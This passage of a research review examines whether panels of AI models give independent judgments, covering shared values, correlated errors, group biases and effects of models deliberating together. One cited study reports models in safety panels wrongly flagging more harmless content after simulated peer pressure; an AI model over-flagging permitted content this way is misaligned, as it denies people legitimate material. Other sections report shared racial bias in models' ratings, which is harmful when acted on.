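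The study has only one dilemma for each pair of values, and the researchers wrote all ten, so a different story about resigning might have given autonomy a different score. The participants were all American. The models answered under their default settings, so the study doesn't show what they would do if a user asked them to respect autonomy, and newer versions of several have since been released. The study did find, however, that participants' political identity hardly predicted which value they put first, so a panel balanced between left and right could still have no member that favours autonomy.

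### Why blending models does not widen their range

Mitic and colleagues also compared the range of the models' values with the range of people's values. They treated each profile as a point in space and measured the volume of each group's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the group's points. The models' hull had about 2% of the volume of the people's hull.

That figure overstates the gap. Five shares that add up to 100% can vary in four dimensions, and a four-dimensional shape that is 39% as wide as another in every direction has only about 2% of its volume. Also, 1,649 people will spread further than 23 models because there are more of them. When the researchers compared the models with random groups of 23 people, and measured both at the same coarse precision, the models' volume was typically 23% of the people's, though it ranged from 8% to 62%. The typical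 difference was therefore about fourfold rather than fiftyfold.

Mitic and colleagues prove that a blend of models can never suit a user better than the best single model in it, if suitability is scored by multiplying the user's weight on each value by the model's weight on it and adding up the results. This is because a blend's score is always an average of its members' scores. Take a user who always ranks autonomy first, then honesty, helpfulness, safety and equity. Across the ten dilemmas, this user chooses those values in 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0% of cases. For this user, Grok 4 scores 0.24 and GPT-5 scores 0.14. A system that passed each question to one of the two at random would score the average, 0.19, so this user should choose Grok 4.

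The proof depends on that scoring rule. If a good match means a profile close to the user's own, a blend can match better than any single model, because a user midway between two models is closer to their average than to either one. But under any rule, a blend cannot give a value more weight than the highest weight among its models. The highest autonomy weight among the 23 models was 16%, and 60% of participants gave autonomy more than that.

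A majority vote would serve these participants even worse. Autonomy featured in four of the dilemmas, and most of the models' answers went against it in each one. A vote over all the answers would never choose autonomy, while a blend occasionally would.

The researchers then asked which new models would help most. They defined a user's loss as the gap between the best possible score and the best score available. Two imaginary models, one devoted entirely to honesty and the other to autonomy, would leave users with 47% less loss on average than all 23 real ones. This comparison favors the imaginary models because each gives one value 100% of the weight. Each value appears in only four of the ten dilemmas, so a real model that chose autonomy whenever it could would normally score about 40%. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying missing priorities than for estimating how much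 two new models would help. When closeness is the rule, three well-placed profiles would suit participants slightly better than the 23 existing ones.

### Easy cases and hard ones

The dilemmas in that study were all meant to be difficult. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) mixed easy and hard cases. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5) gave yes/no verdicts on 100 scenarios, from classic thought experiments to current policy disputes. Their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios, and their agreement on the other 21 was 0.08.

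Madur picked those 21 scenarios because at least one model dissented on each, and no set chosen this way could score much above 0.2, so the result does not mean that models answer hard questions at random. The average agreement between pairs of models implies that about 15 of the 21 scenarios split the models four to one and six split them three to two.

Madur lists the individual votes on 13 of the cases, including ones about pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, desecrating a flag and consensual cannibalism. Every model was the lone dissenter at least once. In all four of the listed three-to-two splits, Claude and GPT-5.5 took one side, DeepSeek and Qwen took the other, and Gemini cast the deciding vote. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but in each of them, replacing Gemini with another model could have reversed the result.

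Madur's discussion names a scenario about predictive policing among the disputed cases, but the full list of 21 omits it. If the list is right, all five models gave the same verdict on that scenario. They would also have agreed on autonomous weapons and on giving governments a way around encryption, because the list includes only one of the ten contemporary dilemmas, about racing to build more capable AI. Informed people plainly disagree on these questions.

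Madur also tested the models with reasoning mode on. On the 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Some rise was likely anyway, because scenarios selected for disagreement in one round tend to show less of it in the next. Over all 100 scenarios, agreement hardly changed, and four that had been unanimous now had one dissenting model each.

Both studies suggest when models agree. In the dilemmas from Mitic and colleagues, models agreed most when one option was to add a warning or advice before helping, as with the cancer patient and the resignation letter. They agreed least on the journalist's question, which set honesty against safety, and next least on lending, which set safety against equity. The models Madur tested agreed on the familiar case of diverting a trolley to kill one person instead of five, but disagreed on its more troubling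 variants. Madur cautions that models may have memorised the usual answers to famous cases, so their agreement on those cases would be weak evidence of how they judge new ones.

### Values in everyday answers

Models also express values when nobody has asked a moral question. Zhang and colleagues gave 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, to 21 models and found that they leaned the same way on two broad dimensions of values. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. The models wrote their own replies, which an AI judge placed on the two dimensions, while people in five countries chose among prepared replies.

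People's preferences spread widely around the middle. When the models wrote in English, almost all their scores fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter, and only 41% of the human scores were at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. The models leaned this way less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards tradition and security. The mayor's staff might therefore get somewhat different answers from the panel if they asked in another language.

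The models could write the missing replies. A set of four ordinary replies from a model included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, but this rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four replies that represented diverse values. So the models were alike more in their default values than in the limits of what they could express, and a panel that only asks each member for its answer will collect those defaults. The political studies cited earlier, most of which placed models left of centre, also measured default answers.

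### The reasons behind the verdicts

Five identical verdicts would be more convincing if the models had reached them in different ways. Madur found some sign that their reasoning differs. When asked to name the ethical theory behind each verdict, Gemini called its answers utilitarian (based on the best overall outcome) about 59% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so about 30% of the time. But these labels are imprecise, and turning on reasoning changed them more often than it changed the verdicts.

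In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared reasons more directly. They gave 500 short moral questions to several models and to a pool of five people, three of whom answered each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human answer on 88% to 89% of the questions. Pairs of these models agreed 91% of the time on average, and pairs of people 88%.

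The difference was much larger in the reasons respondents gave. When they judged an everyday action wrong, they explained why by choosing one or more of ten principles, such as harm, honesty or promise-keeping. The overlap between two respondents is the number of principles both chose divided by the number at least one of them chose, so someone who picks harm and disrespect has an overlap of 0.5 with someone who picks only harm. The overlap averaged 0.69 between two of the leading models and 0.42 between two people. It was 0.35 between a person and a model, but that figure also includes some smaller open models.

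In one question, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. In another, a seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation after selling him a nice truck. All three people thought this reasonable but none of the three leading models did, so a panel of those models would have unanimously disagreed with the people.

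The comparison used only five human annotators, who had similar Central European backgrounds. A more varied group would probably have agreed less, which would widen the gap between models and people. On questions about justice, where each respondent chose a single reason, the leading models agreed only slightly more than the people did (76% against 73%). The models' stated reasons also may not be what produced their verdicts, but they are still the useful part for the mayor's staff. If four models oppose the software and all mention unequal patrols, the staff have only one argument to examine.

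### Arguments in public debates

A city might use a panel only to collect arguments, and let its own officials decide. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how varied those arguments would be. They took 195 questions from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature in which several invited writers answered the same question, and had five models write essays on them too. An AI judge extracted each essay's main argument and decided which arguments in the same debate were substantially the same. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs, and each agreed with the judge on 93.

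In samples of equal size, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In one debate, about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers took that view. Other writers discussed religious purification or the influence of advertising, or pointed out that standards of hygiene differ between cultures.

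Parts of the design make the human writers look more varied than the models. Editors who invite several people to a debate have good reason to choose ones who will say different things. The researchers also removed some of each model's variety by reducing its several essays to one representative argument. But the gap remained among essays that made the same main argument, where 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The human writers more often cited a particular case or a concrete remedy, while the models kept to general principles and hedged more. A similar gap appeared in six recent forums in the *Boston Review*, most of them too new for several of the models to have seen, so the models could not simply have been repeating memorised essays.

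Asking for variety helped, and so did using several models. When Kim and colleagues told the models to make their essays as different as possible, a typical model produced about half of the distinct arguments that the human writers had made, while the five models together produced 73.9%. A panel can therefore supply a wider range of arguments without anyone counting votes. The pooled essays included 98.1% of the arguments that more than one person had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. In a debate about policing, the missing third might include an objection from a resident whose situation nobody else shares.

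The models also took milder positions. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4% of their ordinary essays argued strongly for one side, compared with 76.1% of the human essays. When told to vary their essays, the models divided them between the two sides almost exactly as the human writers had, but their positions became only a little stronger.

### How strong is the evidence for a "hivemind"?

The best-known claim that different models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They then used software to represent the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and compared these lists to score how similar two answers were, with 1 as the highest possible score. Answers to unrelated requests scored between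 0.1 and 0.2, while answers to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues conclude that combining several models may not bring true diversity if their training overlaps.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are the wrong comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a language and a rough format. Using answers supplied by Jiang and colleagues, they measured the similarity of pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so an average of 0.71 to 0.82 between models is less striking than it looks.

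Some of the effect remained, since pairs of answers that a single model gave to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But this comparison only covers a model repeating itself, so it is weak evidence about whether five different models would agree.

The two papers also disagree about the metaphors. Jiang and colleagues describe two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. These answers still show little diversity, with one dominant idea and many rare ones. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are unusually uniform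 or merely conventional. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind exists and argue only that the published evidence had not established it.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with people's. They put 390 requests in 13 languages to 23 openly available models. About three volunteers had already answered each request.

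| Two answers to the same request from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. Still, the similarity between different models was only about halfway between that of different people and that of repeated answers from one model. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the similarity scores. Davey and colleagues ruled this out for repeated answers from one model but did not report the same check for different models.

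Given these results, models are probably more uniform than people in open-ended writing, though by less than the first study suggested. The results are only indirect evidence about values, because two models can use similar words to reach opposite verdicts, and models that choose the same metaphor for time may still disagree about policing. The comparisons of verdicts, reasons and arguments are more useful to the mayor.

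### Where the sameness comes from

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. In post-training, developers first train it on example conversations and then reward answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Many researchers have blamed post-training for making answers uniform.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the problem to an earlier stage of training. They measured how similar a model's repeated answers were after each stage of post-training, using four models whose intermediate versions are public. The answers were already very similar after training on example conversations, before any training on preferences, and the later stages made them only slightly more so.

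They then ran the first stage themselves on a version of Llama that had only been through pretraining. The training examples included 30 metaphors, none about the topics they planned to test, so the model could learn the form of a metaphor without learning what to say about time or doubt. It still settled on a favourite comparison for four of the five topics. Next they added one example for each topic. When the example matched the model's existing favourite, that comparison became dominant, appearing in 48% to 92% of answers. An unlikely example had almost no effect. After training on a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The researchers had to repeat an unlikely metaphor five to seven times before the model adopted it. They also found that models that had only been through pretraining could produce similarly uniform answers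 with suitable prompting.

This is good evidence that pretraining creates preferences and that early post-training brings them out. However, the evidence comes from repetition within single models, and the training experiment used one small model and five metaphors. Applying the finding to a panel of models from different companies requires assuming that the companies pretrain on much the same writing and so instil much the same preferences. That is plausible, but the study did not test it, and a preference for river metaphors may arise differently from a preference for safety over autonomy.

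For value judgments there is more reason to suspect post-training. In the hiring study described earlier, the share of applicants whom nearly all the models rejected roughly tripled after post-training. Kim and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. They tested six automatic evaluators, including some that had learned from human preferences, on pairs of essays from the same debate. All six tended to favour essays that shared a main argument with other essays over those with a unique one. Developers who used such scores as rewards in training would all push their models towards the common arguments.

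Competing companies also face similar outside pressures. In the study by Mitic and colleagues, the GPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek families all came to give more weight to safety and equity and less to honesty and autonomy. The researchers suggest that regulators, standard tests and fear of bad publicity may push companies toward the same defensible middle position, although they cannot tell from their data which of these matters, if any. Greater ability may also contribute. Davey and colleagues found that the better a model handled a language, the more repetitive its answers in that language tended to be, compared with people's.

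A city's options for dealing with a uniform panel depend on why its models agree. If pretraining is mainly responsible, adding a model from a sixth company will probably bring little variety, because it will have learned from much the same writing. If post-training and commercial pressure matter more, companies could offer versions with different priorities. The mayor could then include one that puts autonomy first, though someone would still have to decide how many votes it should have.

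## Do the models' errors and biases cancel out?

Two models can give the same answer to most questions and still make different mistakes on the rest. A majority vote relies on those mistakes being different. Researchers can check how often they differ by using questions with a reference answer.

### Counting independent votes

Suppose each of two models is wrong on 30% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of questions, and if they always erred together, both would be wrong on 30%. The error correlation, r, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. At r = 0.39, both models are wrong on about 17% of questions.

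A formula from survey research converts r into an effective number of votes. Score each model 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and call the variance of one model's score v. The share of the panel that is wrong also varies from question to question. In a panel of n independent models, the variance of that share is v/n, which shrinks as the panel grows because unrelated errors average out. In a panel of k models with an average correlation of r, the variance is larger:

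(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1) r)

The second factor appears because each model's errors tend to coincide with those of the k − 1 others. The effective number of votes is the n that makes the two variances equal:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The formula gives k when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. Nine models with r = 0.39 count as 9/4.12, or about 2.2 votes, and five count as 1.95. As k grows, n approaches 1/r, so with r = 0.39 it stays below about 2.6 however many equally correlated models the panel adds.

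Accuracy has a ceiling too. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each model's errors depend partly on a factor common to all the models and partly on chance. They prove that even the best possible way of combining infinitely many votes then has an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

Here e is one model's error rate, ρ is the correlation between the underlying tendencies to err, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If each model is wrong 30% of the time and r is 0.39, ρ is about 0.59 and the formula gives an error rate of 25%. Combining an unlimited number of such models would therefore give the right answer 75% of the time, compared with 70% for one model and 84% for five independent ones.

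The effective number of votes is an average over all questions, so it may not reflect improvements on a few of them. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one randomly chosen model's vote with the result of a partial test of the program. The effective number of votes hardly changed, but accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points. The whole gain came from the 16% of cases that a single vote had decided, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Replacing one vote with an outside check could have overturned a three-to-two result, but not the mayor's four-to-one result.

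### Nine models worth two votes

The figure of 2.2 votes comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Kohli tested nine models from seven families. The models classified two sets of sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. On a third set, they chose which of two hypotheses was the better explanation. Each of these sets had 1,000 items. For each item, 100 people had provided labels, and Kohli used the majority label as the reference answer. A fourth test, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, had its own answer key.

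| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Predicted for independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Better explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better chatbot reply | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation. Kohli recorded how often each model gave each label for each reference answer, such as "contradiction". The simulation then drew nine votes per item at those rates, with every model voting independently, and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times. The simulated models were exactly as accurate as the real ones, so the gap between predicted and actual accuracy reflects errors that the real models shared.

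Hard items make models err together even if the models share no bias. The simulation allowed for this by using separate error rates for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. Differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap on the first set. Human disagreement is an imperfect guide to which items are hard for models, but the models were also strongly correlated on easy items. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes.

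The errors partly canceled out. On the first set, the nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their vote was right 72.0%. Independent errors would have raised the vote's accuracy to 94%, so the panel achieved about a sixth of that gain. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 91% of the time, compared with nearly 100% in the simulation.

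Human panels did better by the same measure, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels for each item from the 100 that people had given. But the comparison favours people, because the reference answers came from their own majority.

### Why weighting the votes hardly helped

If some models are better than others, a panel could give the better ones more weight. Kohli tried three ways of doing this. The first estimated each model's reliability from the pattern of votes alone. The second weighted models by their accuracy on items with known answers. The third also used the known answers to give less weight to models whose errors overlapped.

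Of the first two methods, the one that used no known answers produced the best result. It raised accuracy on the explanation task from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 10.5% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent voters. But it lowered accuracy on the first set of sentence pairs from 72.0% to 70.7%. The third method closed 20.6% of the gap on chatbot replies but reduced accuracy on explanations to 86.2%, so Kohli considers it unstable.

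Weighting votes by accuracy gave the models similar weights because they were similarly accurate. On the first set, their error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, so the weighted vote was nearly the same as the unweighted one. Estimating reliability from the votes assumes that models err independently, so it can rate models as reliable when they only share a bias. No weighting can produce a right answer that none of the models gave.

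### Which models err together

As in Liu's tests, choosing models from different companies helped only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 between models from the same family. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), and the least correlated was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Llama 4 Scout (0.16). When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

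Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. In one collection of 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company matched more often, by about 2 percentage points in this collection and 7 in a second collection of 349 open models, where sharing an architecture added another 8.

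More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the first collection, the fitted equation implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. One likely reason is that strong models fail mainly on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. Some of their shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key.

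A city that picks the five best models may therefore get five that fail on the same questions. Turkmen and colleagues prove that picking the most accurate models is the best policy if their errors are independent. But on one medical question they give as an example, a group of models from different companies with an average accuracy of 72% reached the right answer, while a group of mostly GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% did not.

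### More votes and more models

Asking each model many times does not solve the problem. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models each yes/no question 25 times, which gave 125 votes per question. They compared five ways of combining the votes, including a plain majority and a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence. None consistently beat a single answer across questions on general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. On the 100 forecasting questions, every method did about as well as guessing.

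On the expert questions, each model was right only 10% to 28% of the time, worse than a coin toss, so voting reinforced wrong answers. The set contained only 35 questions, and the models were weaker than the best commercial ones, so the study is better evidence that extra votes can fail than that they usually do. Voting across models clearly worked in the earlier results on mathematics.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether models would agree when there was no correct answer. They showed models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters, each followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared tendency to pick one letter would not explain the result. The researchers attribute the agreement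 to similarities in how the models process text. If they are right, some agreement on the mayor's question could have nothing to do with policing.

The results of *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the legal test described earlier, are more favourable to voting than its conclusion that a majority vote "does not help". On 305 multiple-choice questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the average model scored only 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better, on average, by using the vote than by picking a model at random. The panel also included some weak models, the worst of which scored 57.7%, so a better-chosen panel might have come closer to the best model's score.

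At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The researchers conclude that the group "knows" the answer and that voting fails to recover it. But each question had four options, so 15 random guesses would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore little evidence of the models' combined knowledge.

### Biases towards social groups

Ratings that are too high can balance ratings that are too low and still leave a bias if most of the errors favour the same group. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested this with news headlines about men and women, young and old people, and White and African American people. Half the headlines were genuine. In the other half, the researchers had swapped the groups, for example by changing a report that more men than women felt better off to say that more women than men did. Eighteen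 models rated how likely each headline was to be real, from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared these ratings with those people gave in an earlier study.

Bias here means the difference between how believable the models rated good news about one group and about the other. On genuine headlines about ethnicity, all but one of the models rated good news about White people significantly more believable than good news about African Americans. The typical difference was 0.24. Part of it could reflect knowledge of real inequalities, since knowing that White Americans are richer on average gives some reason to find such headlines more plausible. But a tool with this tendency would still rate true good news about African Americans as implausible more often.

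Plain averaging left the difference at 0.24, as expected when nearly all the models lean the same way. On altered headlines about gender, only a minority of the models had a statistically significant bias, but the average of eight models was significantly biased in favour of women. Abels and Lenaerts describe this as reinforcing the bias, but the average was no more biased than a typical model (both figures were about 0.11). Averaging had removed much of the unrelated variation that hid the bias in single models. Converting the ratings into yes/no decisions afterwards can make a shared bias larger, for the reason given earlier about votes on privacy.

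The researchers next tried locally weighted averaging, which learns a separate set of weights for each topic. A model that judges headlines about age well and headlines about ethnicity badly can get a large weight on the first topic and a small one on the second. The method learns the weights from headlines whose status is known, and the researchers tested it on other headlines. The table compares groups of eight models, chosen for having the best scores on a general knowledge test. The bias it reports is the bias in favour of White people on genuine headlines.

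| Group | Accuracy, plain average | Bias, plain average | Accuracy, local weights | Bias, local weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 0.17 | 74.9% | 0.08 |
| Models | 65.4% | 0.24 | 75.2% | 0.11 |
| People and models | 67.8% | 0.23 | 81.3% | 0.04 |

Mixed groups did best because the models were more accurate individually and the people made more varied mistakes. The researchers measured how similar two judges' errors were, using a statistic that is 1 if they are right and wrong on the same headlines and 0 if their errors are unrelated. It averaged 0.86 for pairs of models, 0.39 for pairs of people and 0.55 in mixed groups. So when one model was wrong, a person was more likely than another model to be right.

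But adding people did little to reduce the bias until the answers were weighted. The plain average of the mixed group had a bias of 0.23, almost the same as that of the models alone, because people on average leaned the same way. The local weights reduced the bias by giving more influence to the people and models whose answers were most useful on each topic. Learning those weights requires questions with known answers, so the mayor could not learn them just by adding residents to the panel.

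Other studies found less bias or removed more of it. In *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) used questions that invite a stereotype but don't give enough information to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The researchers trained a selector to pick the most neutral models for each question from a pool of more than 50. They measured age bias as the share of stereotyped answers minus the share that reverse the stereotype. The score was 0.25 for the top selected model alone and 0.10 for a committee of seven selected models. However, the researchers could train the selector only because they knew which answer was neutral.

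*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on rating how positive or how toxic a sentence was. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models' average ratings typically differed from people's by only 0.07 points for positivity and 0.16 for toxicity. Biases this small leave a panel little to correct. But on a scale from −3 to 3, the models rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average. A badly chosen scale can bias many models in the same direction, and adding more models would not reveal the bias.

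### From errors to values

In this kind of research, an "error" on a contested normative question is only a departure from a human majority. Even in Kohli's language tasks, this definition is a problem. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 were among the third on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the people gave the same answer as the panel. The models may have shared a mistake on some of these items and a reasonable minority view on others.

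Machidon and colleagues found that three leading models agreed with the human majority on moral questions about 89% of the time and with one another about 91% of the time. Since each question had two possible answers, these rates imply that when one model departed from the majority, another did so about 61% of the time, compared with 11% if the departures were independent. The error correlation is about 0.56, higher than in Kohli's panel, which makes the three models worth about 1.4 independent votes. This estimate counts departures from the majority as errors, although Machidon and colleagues treat the majority as a point of comparison and not as moral truth.

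Part of this correlation may come from the human answers rather than the models. Only three people answered each question, so a different three would sometimes have produced a different majority. When the majority of the three differed from the view of most people, models that agreed with most people would have seemed to err together.

The same problem can be large when the reference is one person's rating. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés fitted various jobs, and calculated each model's errors by subtracting human ratings from its ratings. The errors of typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But every model's error includes whatever was unusual about the same human rating. If two models and a person gave unrelated ratings that varied by the same amount, the two models' errors would still have a correlation of 0.5.

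The result also depends on whose judgments serve as the reference. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared 23 open models with different groups of people on three subjective tasks, including judging how offensive a text was. When the models weren't told to take anyone's perspective, they best matched the judgments of White, college-educated people. The same answers would therefore contain more shared errors if they were scored against a different group's judgments. Telling a model to answer as a member of a minority group tended to move its answers further from that group's judgments, so a panel of models with assigned identities is a poor substitute for asking the people concerned.

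A split among models also doesn't reliably match a split among people. To match the human proportions, Kohli would have had to move 19% of the panel's votes on the third of items where people disagreed least, and 35% where they disagreed most. Some of this mismatch is chance, because nine votes can only roughly match a three-way split. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that strong models such as the Claude 4.5 series were more confident than people on moral dilemmas, even where the models' preferences differed from the human consensus.

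These results give good support to the critics' claim that the mayor's four noes should not be counted as four separate assessments, but they do not show that the critics are right to call the models' shared departures from human majorities a bias.

### A more direct test

Researchers could look for biases without a reference answer by changing a detail that should not matter. They might write two versions of a prompt for each of a few hundred policy proposals, including the policing software, and say in one that a left-wing mayor proposed the policy and in the other that a right-wing mayor did. People who disagree about the software could still agree that its merits don't depend on the mayor's party. The difference between a model's answers to the two versions would measure its partisan bias.

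The researchers would then compare the panel's bias with that of its members. Pooling would remove most of the bias if some models favoured the left-wing mayor and others favoured the right-wing one by similar amounts, but not if they all favoured the same side. Adding equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing people would test whether mixed groups can cancel a bias without learned weights, since the two sides should have opposite partisan biases.

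This test would not detect a shared tendency to put safety above equal treatment, because both considerations are relevant to the decision. To test for that, the city would need to choose a population as its standard. Researchers could give a representative sample of residents the evidence on a range of local disputes, and ask the models to predict what most residents would decide. They should split the residents into two groups, one to supply the reference answers and the other to serve as a human panel, so that the panel is not scored against its own answers. If the models erred in different directions, a panel of models would be a better guide to residents' opinion than a single model. If they all overestimated how much weight residents give to equal treatment, for example, adding models would not help, and the city would do better to ask the residents.

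## What happens when the models discuss the question first?

A vote gives a verdict that rests on a mistake the same weight as a well-founded one. One of the mayor's five models might oppose the policing software because it assumes that the software names likely offenders, when the software actually predicts where crime is likely. In a discussion, another model could correct the error. A lone dissenter could also raise a point that the other four had missed. Supporters of deliberation therefore expect a better-informed vote if the models first read and answer one another's arguments.

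Discussion has a drawback, which is that the models' votes are no longer independent. A unanimous vote after discussion could mean that one model made a decisive argument, or that the others copied whichever model spoke first. Researchers cannot score verdicts on contested questions for accuracy, so they compare the answers models give alone with those they give after discussion, and look for what caused any changes.

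### Groups made of copies of one model

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Working alone, a model rated the acceptability of an action, such as harming one person to save several, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment. Each copy then reflected privately and gave a final rating.

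The groups found harming one person to save others more acceptable than the solo models did. The difference was clear in personal dilemmas, where someone harms a person directly, for instance by pushing one person to their death to save five. There was no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many.

For personal dilemmas the shift was 0.59 on the log-odds scale, so discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8. If a model alone rated a sacrifice at 5 or higher 30% of the time, a group would do so about 44% of the time. All six models shifted toward higher ratings, Gemma 3 the most and GPT-4.1 the least, and pairs shifted about as much as groups of three.

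Since every member of a group was the same model, the shift cannot have come from mixing different views. Part of it may come from answering a second time. In Hu and Qu (2026), *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, six openly available models judged whether pieces of content were harmful, first alone and then again after six simulated peers had declined to comment. The models wrongly flagged 36.4% of the harmless items the first time and 56.5% the second.

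Keshmirian and colleagues tested several explanations for the shift, but their results are hard to reconcile, so its cause is much less well established than the shift itself. One questionnaire separately measures willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others and equal concern for everyone, including strangers. They report in the text that equal concern rose in groups, but their figures for individual models show it falling in five of the six, while willingness to harm rose in five. If the signs in those figures are reversed, equal concern rose but willingness to harm fell, which would fit badly with the main finding. Another test found a barely significant shift, and only towards actions that had the best outcome and broke no moral rule.

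The effect may not extend to the mayor's question. The software would do its harm through a policy, which seems closer to the impersonal dilemmas. These results therefore give little reason to expect discussion to push the panel towards a yes.

### Human groups shift too

Several experiments cited by Keshmirian and colleagues found that people also become more willing to sacrifice one person for many when they decide in groups. A defender of deliberation can point out that few people would take this as a reason for juries and committees to stop discussing their decisions. Discussion would be pointless if it never changed anyone's verdict, so a shift is not a fault in itself.

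Whether the shift is an improvement depends on its cause. The most recent human study attributed it entirely to people giving more weight to consequences, which might result from thinking harder. Earlier studies proposed causes that reflect less well on the groups' judgment, such as reduced stress or a feeling of connection to the other members. The human results therefore don't show that groups judge better, nor do they show that a similar shift among models is an improvement when its cause is unknown.

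Human groups also have an advantage over groups of copies, because their members have had different experiences. If three residents discuss the software, one might be someone the police often stop and another might own a shop that has been burgled, and each can tell the others something new. Copies of a model may happen to produce different points, but none has information that the others lack.

### Different models on everyday disputes

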